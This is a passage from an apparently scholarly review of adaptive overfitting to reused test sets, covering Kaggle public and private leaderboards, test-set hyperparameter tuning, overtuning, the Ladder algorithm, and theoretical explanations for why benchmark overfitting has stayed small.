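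Their human results suggest an explanation other than overfitting. The authors answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on training examples. They averaged 95.1 on the old questions and 92.4 on the new Wikipedia questions, almost exactly the same scores as XLNet. Nobody had selected these people for their scores on the old test set, so something else lowered their average by 2.7 points, perhaps less consistent reference answers. It probably lowered the best models' scores by a similar amount.

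SQuAD also allows a comparison without new data. Its creators published a development set with answers, which researchers used heavily to choose between models, but kept the answers to the official test set hidden. Scores on the two sets agreed closely, with a slope of 0.97. Only three models had development scores well out of line with their test scores, and their developers had trained them directly on the development set. The comparison could therefore detect severe overfitting. Kaggle competitions provide many comparisons of this kind through their public and private scores.

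## How much overfitting do Kaggle competitions and controlled experiments show?

In each competition, Kaggle shuffles the test examples, releases them all without labels and secretly assigns each one to a public or a private part. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set but see only their scores on the public part until the deadline. Kaggle then reveals the private scores, which decide who wins.

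If a competition's test data is split at random into public and private parts, both parts come from the same distribution, so there is no distribution gap like the one that complicated the ImageNet results. Any difference between a model's public and private scores must then come from adaptive overfitting or chance, and the difference to expect from chance can be calculated from the sizes of the two parts.

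Roelofs and colleagues applied this comparison to classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions. They kept only scoring measures that at least ten competitions used, which left 120 competitions, 34 of them scored by accuracy. The incentives in these competitions probably reduce overfitting compared with academic benchmarks, because an entrant who chases the public score at the expense of the private one loses the prize, while a researcher who overfits a published benchmark gets a better number to publish.

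### Public and private scores in 120 competitions

Roelofs and colleagues first plotted each submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. Widespread overfitting would flatten this graph, as it would have with the new ImageNet images. In 33 of the 34 accuracy competitions, however, the points lay close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. The largest competition, on predicting voting outcomes, drew 35,247 submissions for about 249,000 public examples. If one entrant had been able to use all those scores, the majority-vote attack could have produced a gap of about 12 percentage points between public and private accuracy.

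They then looked only at the 10% of submissions with the highest public scores, since entrants had the most opportunity to adapt these to the public examples. In a contest run by the insurer Allstate, where accuracy was around 55%, this group's public scores were about one point higher than its private scores. In a speech recognition contest, the private scores were about one point higher than the public ones, even though entrants had made 24,263 submissions and there were only 3,171 public examples. Across the competitions scored by accuracy, the gap between public and private scores for top submissions was typically below one point, apart from a few outliers.

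Some of that gap would appear even if entrants hadn't adapted to the public scores. A submission can reach the top 10% by being good or by being lucky on the public examples, so the top group contains a disproportionate number of lucky submissions. Their luck doesn't carry over to the private examples, so the gap among top submissions tends to overstate how much entrants tuned to the feedback.

In their third analysis, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the remaining differences. They held each submission's total number of mistakes fixed and calculated a p-value, the probability that randomly dividing the test set into public and private parts again would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. If chance were the only cause and the submissions were independent, these p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some competitions came close to this, but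 most of the four largest had far too many small p-values.

One reason is the size of the test sets. The Allstate contest had 59,657 public and 139,199 private examples. At 55% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

$$\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{59{,}657} + \tfrac{1}{139{,}199}\right)} \approx 0.0024,$$

or about a quarter of a point. A one-point gap is four standard errors, which would occur in about one random division in 25,000. Even half a point would count as statistically significant by the usual 5% standard, though hardly anyone would care about it in practice.

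The submissions are also not independent. Many entrants use the same software, so their models make similar mistakes, and Kaggle scores them all on the same public and private parts of the test set. If the public part happens to contain slightly more easy examples, thousands of submissions get small p-values at once.

These two reasons don't fully explain why, in all four competitions, the p-values were smallest for the top submissions, larger for all submissions and largest for each team's first attempt. Mild adaptive overfitting would produce this ordering, although picking submissions by their public scores also contributes to it. One reviewer of the paper by Roelofs and colleagues suggested a more precise conclusion than theirs, that there is strong evidence that overfitting exists and that it is mild.

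The evidence from the other 86 competitions is weaker because Kaggle published only total scores, which are not enough to calculate margins of error for measures other than accuracy. Their plots looked similar, with most competitions near the diagonal and a few outliers. The study did not cover competitions to predict quantities, such as prices or sales.

### What went wrong in the exceptions

In most competitions scored on accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points in either direction, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger differences, with public scores well above private ones. Roelofs and colleagues traced each of these larger differences to a problem with the test data.

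The largest difference came from a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot, whose organizers confirmed that they had not split the data into comparable parts. Another contest had a public test set of only 90 examples. With so few examples, a model that is right 80% of the time has a margin of error of about eight points, and entrants can work out many of the labels from their scores. Two more had private test sets of 100 and 209 examples. A small private set cannot cause adaptive overfitting, since nobody sees its scores in time to react to them, but it makes the comparison unreliable. Averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't help much, because they are all scored on the same randomly drawn examples.

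The fifth contest used magnetic recordings of brain activity, with about 4,000 test examples from only seven people. The formulas for sampling error assume independent examples, but recordings from the same person have a lot in common. The effective sample size for estimating how well a model works on new people is therefore closer to seven than to 4,000.

Another reviewer objected to setting this contest aside. The organizers had put different people in the public and private parts, which is sensible if the model will be used on new people. In the reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is a particular problem when the two datasets come from similar but slightly different distributions. The 34 competitions provide little evidence about that case, because Roelofs and colleagues treated such contests as outliers.

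The reviewer may have had in mind something like the M5 contest on forecasting Walmart sales, which *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) describes. Its public scores covered one 28-day period and its private scores a later one. Many leading teams found that multiplying their forecasts by a factor between 1.02 and 1.05 improved their public scores, and they expected sales to keep rising in June, as in earlier years. Sales did not keep rising, and some teams in the public top 100 fell a long way. Tuning to the public scores had made the teams more vulnerable to the distribution gap, but this was not adaptive overfitting in the strict sense, because the multiplier would probably have improved forecasts for other products in the public period too.

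Test set size matters even when the split is random. Roelofs and colleagues found the largest differences mostly in small competitions, many of them set up for university classes, and suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. This rule of thumb comes from 32 competitions, and overfitting can't be separated from noise in these results because both shrink as test sets grow.

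### Medical competitions with few patients

Medical datasets rarely reach that size, and some of the clearest cases of overfitting come from medical imaging. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* (Elhalawani, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest to predict from scans whether a throat tumour was caused by a virus. Kaggle randomly divided 165 test patients into a public half and a private half. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The leader on the public half had a perfect score of 1.0 but finished last on the private half with 0.52. The eventual winner scored 0.92 on the private half, so those patients were not unusually hard to classify.

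In a competition on detecting lung cancer, the public test set contained 198 patients. According to *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*, one participant worked out all of the patients' labels from the leaderboard and shared the method, and several others used it to get perfect public scores. The leaderboard reported log loss to five digits, and log loss depends on the probability a submission gives to each correct answer. An entrant can choose probabilities for a few patients so that every combination of their labels yields a different score, and then identify the labels from the score. Two of the ten best models in the final ranking had done worse than random guessing on the public set.

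Reading off labels is an attack, and it shows only that small test sets with precise scores are easy to exploit. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (*Machine learning for medical imaging*, 2022) looked at more ordinary behaviour in eight Kaggle competitions. They compared the winner's lead over the model at the edge of the top 10% with the spread of the differences between public and private scores. In five competitions, the spread was larger than the lead, so the private ranking at the top may have been largely luck. In two, the lead was larger.

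In the remaining competition, entrants outlined collapsed lungs on X-rays. Private scores were systematically lower than public ones, by more than the winner's lead. Varoquaux and Cheplygina call this overfitting, though they note that a difference between the public and private images could produce the same gap. The winner's lead was small, so even a modest gap could exceed it.

Small test sets do not always lead to overfitting. *Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics* describes a 2012 contest on tracing the outlines of neurons. The organizers computed public scores from only 10 of 30 test images and found no overfitting. But each image contains many neurons, so 10 images provide much more information than 10 diagnoses.

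### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Kaggle's records show what entrants did, but nobody controlled how much they used the public scores. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, by Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, describes an experiment in which that amount is known. Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Researchers are supposed to choose them on a validation set, a portion of the data separate from the training and test sets. In practice, developers of some well-known language models have published results on the same examples they used to pick the best run.

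The experiment used five datasets and eight models for each. One run went as follows:

1. Draw a fresh random division of the data into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, including the random seed that sets the model's starting point, and train a model with each.
3. Score all 30 on both the validation set and the test set.
4. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and compare their test scores.

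The difference in the last step is the inflation from test-tuning. It cannot be negative, since the second model has the highest test score of the 30. The validation and test sets are random draws from the same data, so the two chosen models should on average be about equally good on new data. The average inflation is therefore a direct estimate of the adaptivity gap. The experiment required 36,000 trained models, because each of the 40 pairs of model and dataset had 30 runs of 30 models.

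| Dataset | Examples available | Average inflation | Models that overtake a rival if only they tune on the test set | Models that overtake a rival if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2,767 | 1.8 points | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.1 points | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 4,076 | 1.3 points | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
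| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.6 points | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 points | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

*Averages calculated from the results for the eight models on each dataset. The examples available cover training, validation and test sets together.*

Inflation was largest on the smallest dataset, where it reached 2.8 points for one model, and almost disappeared on the largest. On CIFAR-10, the two rules picked the same model in nearly half of the runs. Fregonara and colleagues also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on CIFAR-10.1, the set of 2,000 new images from the replication study. The test-tuned and validation-tuned settings did equally well there, within the noise. The small advantage from test-tuning was therefore luck on particular images, and test-tuning made the model neither better nor worse.

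For 35 of the 40 pairs, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation of a model's score from one run to the next. Inflation this small can still matter because test-tuning pushes every run's score in the same direction. Repeating an experiment therefore doesn't average it out, as it does random variation.

The experiment also covers only a mild form of reuse. All 30 combinations were fixed before anyone saw a score, so the scores affected which one was selected but not how later models were designed. Fregonara and colleagues warn that the gaps could be larger when people or programs adjust models after each score.

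### When only some competitors tune on the test set

Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set. The best model stayed the best on all five datasets, and the only two changes were swaps between adjacent models whose scores differed by 0.3 points or less. Rankings changed a lot when only one model was tuned on the test set.

If two models are both tuned on the test set, they gain similar amounts, so most of the advantage cancels. When tuned on the validation set, the language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored 73.6% and 73.1% on the RTE test set. Tuning DeBERTa on the test set instead raised its score to 74.7%, about a point above the validation-tuned RoBERTa. But tuning RoBERTa on the test set raised its score to 74.9%, which put it ahead again. A tuned model's score on the data used for tuning is partly luck, and that luck counts towards its test score only if it was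 tuned on the test set.

When two models are compared, the inflation from choosing the version with the best test score cancels only if both models had a similar number of attempts. In the experiment, every model had 30. The highest of 30 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.2 above it. A laboratory that tries 1,000 versions therefore has an advantage over one that tries 30, even if both use the test set to choose. The advantage grows slowly with the number of attempts, but leading models often differ by so little that a small advantage can change their ranking.

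Leaderboards with public test labels mix entries tuned on the test set with entries tuned on validation data, and readers can't tell them apart. Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, measured how this can affect a ranking. They studied 22 public leaderboards for predicting ADMET properties, which describe how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic. For each leaderboard, they built a model whose input features and hyperparameters they chose using only training data. They then built a second version, choosing both on the test set.

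The honest models reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards, while the test-tuned models did so on 10 and came first on five. Test-tuning raised the AUC for predicting liver injury from 0.86 to 0.94 and the rank from 16th to 2nd. These gains are much larger than those in the table above. Koleiev and colleagues added groups of features one at a time, keeping those that helped, and then used a program that picks new hyperparameters based on earlier scores. These many rounds of feedback may explain part of the difference, but no experiment has separated their effect from that of different data and models.

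Some real entries had the same advantage by accident. One developer's code split the full dataset again before tuning two leading models, which put test molecules in the validation set. When Koleiev and colleagues corrected the mistake, one model fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth.

Even so, test-tuning did not beat the strongest competitors. MapLight, a model that uses the same features for every property, was in the top three on 17 of the 22 leaderboards, while the test-tuned models were in the top three on 10. The test-tuned model for predicting how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream ranked 21st. Test-tuning couldn't make up for a poor choice of method, though it could lift a mediocre model past many rivals with similar scores.

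### When further search makes the model worse

A model with an inflated score may still be the best one available. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) studies a more harmful possibility, in which a search replaces a model with a worse one that has a better validation score. Suppose a search starts from a model with a true error rate of 15%, then finds one with 10% error on the validation set and 11% true error, and later switches to one with 9% validation error and 12% true error. The final model's validation error is three points too low, and its true error is one point higher than that of the model it replaced. Schneider and colleagues call this one-point increase in true error overtuning.

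Formally, let $\lambda^*_t$ be the settings with the best validation score after $t$ attempts, and $\text{err}(\lambda)$ the true error of a model with settings $\lambda$. Overtuning is

$$\text{err}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\, \text{err}(\lambda^*_{t'}).$$

To compare different problems, they divide this by the largest improvement in true error that the search achieved over its starting point. In the example, the search improved the true error by four points and then lost one, so its relative overtuning is 0.25. A value above 1 means the search ended with a worse model than it started with.

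Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of hyperparameter searches that had both validation and test scores. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and in 70% the loss was less than a tenth of the improvement. In about 10%, however, the final model was worse than the first one tried. That last figure may overstate the problem, because it includes searches with very small changes, such as a gain of 0.002 in the test score followed by a loss of 0.003, although it excludes those that never gained at least 0.001. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the loss relative to the improvement can exaggerate the problem when there was little to gain.

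The collections also varied widely, from one with almost no overtuning to two with overtuning in more than half of their searches. To find out why, Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 searches of 500 attempts each, in which the original researchers had systematically varied the conditions. With 5,000 examples instead of 500, the odds of overtuning were about half as high. Using a fifth of 500 examples for validation gives a set of only 100, about as small as the smallest test sets on Kaggle. Repeated cross-validation, which uses different parts of the data for validation in turn and averages the scores, lowered the odds by almost 40% compared with a single validation set.

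The type of model mattered even more. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear method. Longer searches also raised the odds, but the effect levelled off after roughly three quarters of the 500 attempts.

Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two programs that use earlier scores to decide what to try next. These programs were slightly more likely to overtune (9% and 21% higher odds), but when they did, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. One of them, HEBO, also ended up with a final model closer to the best it had tried than random search did. If feedback were the main danger, both programs should have done clearly worse than random search.

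## Which features of models and feedback keep overfitting small?

The majority-vote attack relies on conditions that ordinary research rarely meets. The attacker gets an exact score for every submission, the submissions are unrelated to one another, each example has only two possible labels, and the attacker remembers every score and uses them all at the end. Most proposed explanations for small adaptivity gaps rest on the claim that real researchers or models don't meet one of these conditions.

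### Reacting only to clear records

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards on which only the best score matters. For each submission, the leaderboard does the following:

1. Compute the submission's accuracy on the test set.
2. If this beats the displayed score by more than a fixed margin $\eta$, display the new accuracy, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, leave the displayed score as it was and reveal nothing else.

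With a margin of one point and a displayed score of 80%, a submission that scores 80.6% gets the same reply as one that scores 62%. An attacker who submits random lists therefore can't tell which ones did slightly better than chance.

The proof counts possible histories, like the tree argument for the ordinary holdout. Accuracy can rise by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times before it reaches 100%. To reconstruct everything the leaderboard revealed, one needs to know only when those rises happened and what the display showed after each. This leaves at most about $(4k/\eta)^{1/\eta+2}$ histories for $k$ submissions, compared with $(n+1)^k$ for exact scores. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every model in the smaller tree gives

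$$\Pr\big(|\text{displayed score} - \text{best population accuracy so far}| > \varepsilon+\eta\big) \le \exp\!\big(-2\varepsilon^2 n + (\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2)\ln\tfrac{4k}{\eta} + 1\big).$$

A larger margin makes the tree smaller but the display coarser. The margin that best balances the two gives an error of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so the error depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm.

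For 10,000 test examples and a 5% risk of failure, the formula allows an error of about 16 points after 1,000 submissions and 19 points after a million. The Ladder's guarantee hardly weakens with reuse, whereas the ceiling for exact scores was already 68 points after 1,000 submissions. The theorem can therefore explain why heavy reuse need not be disastrous. But most Kaggle competitions have gaps of a point or less, far below 16 points, so the theorem does not explain why the observed gaps are so small.

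The Ladder did much better than its guarantee when Blum and Hardt attacked it. They adapted the majority vote to combine only the lists that had set a new record, since the leaderboard reveals nothing about the others. The final score was off by no more than one would expect from the luckiest random list. The vote gained little because records soon become rare, leaving few lists to combine. The tenth random list has one chance in ten of being the best so far, and the thousandth has one in a thousand, so a thousand lists produce only about seven or eight records on average.

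Honest entrants would lose little under this rule. Blum and Hardt replayed the submissions from the photo-quality contest through a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the record holder. In the top ten, two places changed on the private leaderboard and three on the public one.

Blum and Hardt suggest that the same mechanism may protect test sets that don't use the Ladder algorithm. Researchers are in effect following the algorithm if they check only whether their latest model scores well above the previous best. The models that Recht and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 ranged from 83% to 98% accuracy, which leaves room for about 30 records that each improve on the last by at least half a percentage point. If researchers reacted only to those records, they had only about 30 scores to adapt to, even though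 more than 15,000 papers report CIFAR-10 results.

This argument depends on whether researchers try to beat a shared record or their own. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses a participant who holds $M$ accounts, each with its own Ladder, and finds that the test set must grow in proportion to $M$. A hundred laboratories that each try to beat their own best score, and share what they learn, resemble one participant with a hundred accounts.

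Researchers also pay attention to scores that don't clearly beat the record. A hyperparameter search may use every score it receives, and people publish gains far smaller than any sensible margin, such as Cutout's 0.1-point gain on CIFAR-10.

A better leaderboard rule could strengthen the guarantee, but no rule can achieve an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even for models fixed in advance. Hardt later added randomness to the Ladder and reduced the error from about $n^{-1/3}$ to about $n^{-0.4}$. Any further improvement would also improve on the best known methods for answering adaptive questions in general, which researchers have been unable to do for years.

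### More criteria create more records

The Ladder assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as best. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, examine what happens when a benchmark has several criteria and its users weight them differently. Suppose three models arrive in turn, with these error rates on two tasks:

- Model A: 10% and 90%
- Model B: 40% and 40%
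- Model C: 90% and 10%

If a user weights both tasks equally, B beats A by 40% to 50%, and C sets no record. But C is the best model by a wide margin for a user who cares only about the second task. A leaderboard that serves both users has to reveal something about all three models.

In their formal setting, a developer submits a model in each round and a user chooses a weighting of the $d$ criteria. The leaderboard returns only an estimate of the best score so far under that weighting. For a fixed accuracy and risk of failure, the required test set size grows in proportion to $\log k$ if $d$ is fixed, where $k$ is the number of submissions. Once $d$ exceeds a constant times $\log k$, the required size grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, as it does when an analyst may ask arbitrary adaptive questions. For a million submissions, $\ln k$ is about 14 and $\sqrt{k}$ is 1,000, although unknown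 constants multiply both.

The required size grows this fast because the criteria can allow a long sequence of models in which each beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting, and the length of this sequence can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. In the proof, an analyst takes such a sequence and encodes a question about the test set in a small part of each model's score. Each model sets a record under its weighting, so an accurate leaderboard has to reveal that model's score, which contains the answer.

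The growth is exponential only if users can blend criteria freely. If they compare models on only one criterion at a time, the number of records with margin $\gamma$ is at most about $d/\gamma$, and it takes on the order of $k$ criteria to reach the $\sqrt{k}$ rate. The $\sqrt{k}$ rate applies even when the leaderboard hides the scores and shows only which model is approximately best.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four benchmarks for language models. They picked two models with complementary errors and built "routers", each of which used a random rule to choose which of the two models answered each question. They submitted the routers under two kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback revealed a router's average score only if it set a new record. Pareto feedback revealed a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better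 on at least one. They combined the promising rules by majority vote to produce the final router. They submitted 2,048 routers to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
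| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

*Score gaps are 90th percentiles, over 250 trials, of the largest difference between the best published score on the reused questions and the best score on held-out questions. A false winner ranks first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.*

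Pareto feedback led to larger gaps on all four benchmarks. The gaps somewhat overstate the effect of the attack, because they include ordinary chance differences between the two sets of questions. The false winners are harder to explain by chance, since no final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial.

The scalar feedback had no margin and counted any improvement as a record, so its high rate of false winners is weak evidence against the Ladder, which requires a margin. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell from 56.0% to 8.4% under scalar feedback, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% under Pareto feedback. A margin therefore provides much of the protection against false winners when there is a single score, and less when there are several.

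Developers don't build language models by submitting 32,768 random routers. Allouah and Duchi say that their attacks show a vulnerability, and they leave open how often ordinary development encounters it. If models that do well on one task usually do well on the others, few models will rank first under any weighting of the tasks, so having many criteria will create few extra records.

### Models that make the same mistakes

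*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) studied 66 of the ImageNet models from the replication study. It measured the similarity of two models as the probability that both are right or both are wrong on an image. If two models with error rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ made their mistakes independently, this would be $\mu_1\mu_2 + (1-\mu_1)(1-\mu_2)$, which averages 0.62 for these models. The actual average was 0.85. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

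When a test set gives one model a misleading score, it often gives similar models misleading scores too. The union bound adds up the models' separate chances of a misleading score as though no two scores could be misleading at once, so for similar models it overestimates the chance that at least one score is misleading.

Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 images while keeping a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of population accuracy. The ordinary bound allows 257,397 models with an accuracy of 75.6%. Accounting for the models' similarity of 0.85 raises this number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if one also assumes that some images are easy for every model and that models err independently on the rest.

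These multiples have little effect on the margin of error because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. By the ordinary formula, testing four times as many models would widen a one-point margin to only about 1.04 points, and testing 100 million would widen it to about 1.17. Similarity therefore does little to shrink the margin when the models are fixed in advance.

Similarity between models could matter more for adaptive choices, where the tree of possible models is enormous. Mania and colleagues prove that if every model in the tree is close enough to one in a limited set of reference models, the worst-case error can grow with $k^{1/4}$ instead of $k^{1/2}$. But for 1,000 scores on 50,000 images, their condition requires each possible model to agree with a reference model on about 99.98% of images. The set of reference models may be very large, so an average similarity of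 85% among published models doesn't show whether real research meets the condition.

We can estimate how much similarity between models would weaken the majority-vote attack. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 30% of the examples, and an attacker submits random mixtures of the two. Any two mixtures then agree on 85% of examples on average, about as much as the ImageNet models do. The attacker can manipulate only the 30% where the two models differ, which acts as a smaller two-class test set. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the gap is about 5 points, compared with 10 for unrelated lists. The routers of Allouah and Duchi are mixtures of this kind, and their attack succeeded, so similarity alone does not stop someone who combines models systematically.

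Similarity also makes comparisons between models more reliable, as Yadav and Bottou argued for MNIST. For two ImageNet models with 75.6% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.17 points if they are 85% similar, and 0.27 if they err independently.

Automatic searches produce similar models too. Mania and colleagues used DARTS, a program that searches for good network designs, on CIFAR-10. Twenty randomly selected designs had an average accuracy of 96.8% and a similarity of 97.5%. If the models made errors independently, their similarity would be about 93.8%, so most of the similarity comes from their high accuracy. As models improve on a benchmark, there are fewer examples on which they can differ, and Mania and colleagues suggest this can make overfitting harder over time. They leave open why models agree so much more than their accuracy implies, and whether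 the same holds outside image classification.

### More than two possible answers

With two classes, knowing that a label is wrong reveals the right one, so the attacker in the majority vote can flip every label in a list that scores below one half. With 1,000 classes, as on ImageNet, a wrong guess still leaves 999 possibilities.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, worked out how much this helps. They consider an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels, so that random guessing among $m$ classes scores $1/m$. With probability $1-\delta$, after $k$ scores the attacker's accuracy on the test set exceeds $1/m$ by at most

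$$2\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{b}{nm}},\ \frac{b}{n}\right\}, \qquad b = k\ln(n+1) + \ln(1/\delta).$$

As long as the square root is the larger term, an attacker needs on the order of $m$ times as many scores to reach a given gap. Once it is no longer the larger term, each score can add roughly one correct example, up to a logarithmic factor.

On ImageNet, with 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, the bound's square-root term is the larger one only until about the fifth score. After 100 scores, the bound is 4.3 points, compared with 10.4 for the ordinary ceiling, which does not depend on the number of classes. After 1,000 scores, the bound is 43 points, worse than the ordinary ceiling of 33. The bound therefore improves on the ordinary ceiling only for the first few hundred scores, and ImageNet has had far more.

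Practical attacks produce much less overfitting than this bound permits. Feldman and colleagues describe an attack that nearly reaches it by reconstructing some of the labels exactly, but the attack requires access to the test images and, in general, far too much computation. Their efficient attack infers each label separately from the scores of random guesses, and they prove that its gap is at least of order $\sqrt{k/n}/m$. They conjecture that no attack of this type can do better. If they are right, having 1,000 classes protects much better against feasible attacks than the bound suggests.

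Real attackers also have some idea of the labels, because they can start from a good model. Feldman and colleagues gave their attack the predictions of a ResNet-50 network that scored 75.1% on ImageNet, along with 5,200 scores:

- Using the network's predicted probabilities as a starting point gained 0.42 points.
- Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident gained 1.44 points.
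- Also restricting the choice to the network's top two guesses for each image gained 3.0 points.

The last version works because the right label was among the good model's top two guesses for 85.3% of images, which in effect reduced a problem with 1,000 classes to one with two. Even so, the gain of 3.0 points is well below the roughly 10 points that the majority vote would gain with the same number of scores on a two-class test set of the same size.

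The number of classes can't be the main reason benchmarks in general show so little overfitting. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have only ten classes each, and neither shows much overfitting despite heavy reuse. Feldman and colleagues suggest more modestly that the remaining uncertainty about labels makes overfitting harder, and that an effective attack requires more sophistication than well-meaning researchers are likely to reach by accident.

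### Analysts who forget, or stop reacting

The worst-case analyst remembers every score and may react to it in any way. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, replace this figure with one whose knowledge changes according to a rule. The analyst's state of knowledge $h_t$ depends on the previous state and the latest answer $a_{t-1}$,

$$h_t = \psi_t(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

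and the analyst chooses the next question on the basis of $h_t$ alone.

A *progressive* analyst gives more weight to recent results. Each update multiplies the difference between any two earlier states by at most $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is below 1, so the influence of old answers fades. Zrnic and Hardt prove that the error after $t$ questions with single-number answers is at most of order $\sqrt{K\log(t)/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. $K$ is roughly $\log(1/(1-\lambda))/\log(1/\lambda)$ and acts as the number of recent answers that still matter. Ignoring constants, $K$ is about 22 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 460 for $\lambda = 0.99$. A majority vote among 22 random lists on 10,000 examples would give a gap of only about 1.5 points.

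A *conservative* analyst instead settles on a view early and reacts less and less to new results. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, behaves this way if its steps shrink over time. The error is of order $(K\log t)^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, where $K$ now measures how soon the analyst stops reacting. That guarantee requires the organizer to add noise to the answers, but public test sets give exact scores. The result for progressive analysts needs only light rounding, so it is closer to how benchmarks operate.

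These guarantees are fragile. Zrnic and Hardt show that limiting an analyst to the last few questions and answers alone gives no protection in the worst case, because the analyst could encode older results in each new question and so carry them forward indefinitely. They also show that both types of analyst can overfit as badly as an unrestricted one if their state can hold numbers of unlimited precision, since distant decimal places could store old results. They therefore assume finite precision, which is true of computers and presumably of people.

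Human researchers don't hide scores in decimal places, so the larger problem is that we don't know their $\lambda$. Zrnic and Hardt cite psychological evidence that people overweight recent or initial information, but they do so to motivate their definitions, not to estimate the parameters. Research communities also retain information longer than individuals do, because papers and code libraries preserve designs that won on ImageNet years ago, and later models build on them.

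### What the research community rewards

Moritz Hardt offers a more social explanation. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes the field's "iron rule" of beating the record. Under this rule, a researcher gains little from a lower score, so there is less reason to study it or build on it. This explains why researchers would respond mainly to clear improvements, which the Ladder argument does not. Allouah and Duchi cite Hardt's book and the original Ladder paper for the view that responding this way protects a benchmark.

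In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt regards model rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks because they tend to replicate on other data, whereas accuracy figures do not. If researchers use scores mostly to decide which model is better, inflation that affects all models equally does little harm. The experiment by Fregonara and colleagues supports this, since rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set.

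Unlike the Ladder, the norm rewards any record, however small. In the attacks on HELM Capabilities, a rule that accepted every record let through almost seven times as many false winners as one that required a half-point margin. The norm also governs what researchers publish more than what they do beforehand, so someone who tries 200 variants and publishes only the best has still seen all 200 scores.

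Hardt writes that researchers got away with neglecting the methodology "mostly by sheer luck". Hardt also warns that stable rankings may not carry over to benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models. That instability comes from how the benchmark aggregates its tasks and would occur even if nobody had reused the test set.

### Which explanations can be tested against each other

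Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these factors, and the theory allows this. The norm of beating the record and attention to clear records are hardly separate explanations, since one provides a reason for the other. Model similarity and the number of classes limit what an analyst can gain from a score, regardless of how the analyst uses it. These two protections overlap, so their effects can't simply be added. An accurate model leaves few uncertain examples, which makes it resemble other accurate models and gives an attacker few examples to exploit.

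The explanations do differ in when they predict that overfitting should increase:

| Explanation | Overfitting should increase when |
|---|---|
| Attention to clear records | developers use every score, or many criteria produce many records |
| Similar models | developers try designs that make very different mistakes |
| Many classes | only two answers are plausible for each example |
| Limited memory | a program stores all earlier scores and keeps using them |
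| Norm of beating the record | researchers earn credit for tiny gains or for results below the record |

Automated search programs can keep and use every score, so they help test whether overfitting stays small because of the models or because analysts ignore or forget some scores. Schneider and colleagues compared two such programs with random search and found that they overtuned only slightly more often, which favours explanations based on the models. This evidence is limited because each search varied the settings of a single type of model, so the candidates were probably more alike than those of a whole research community.

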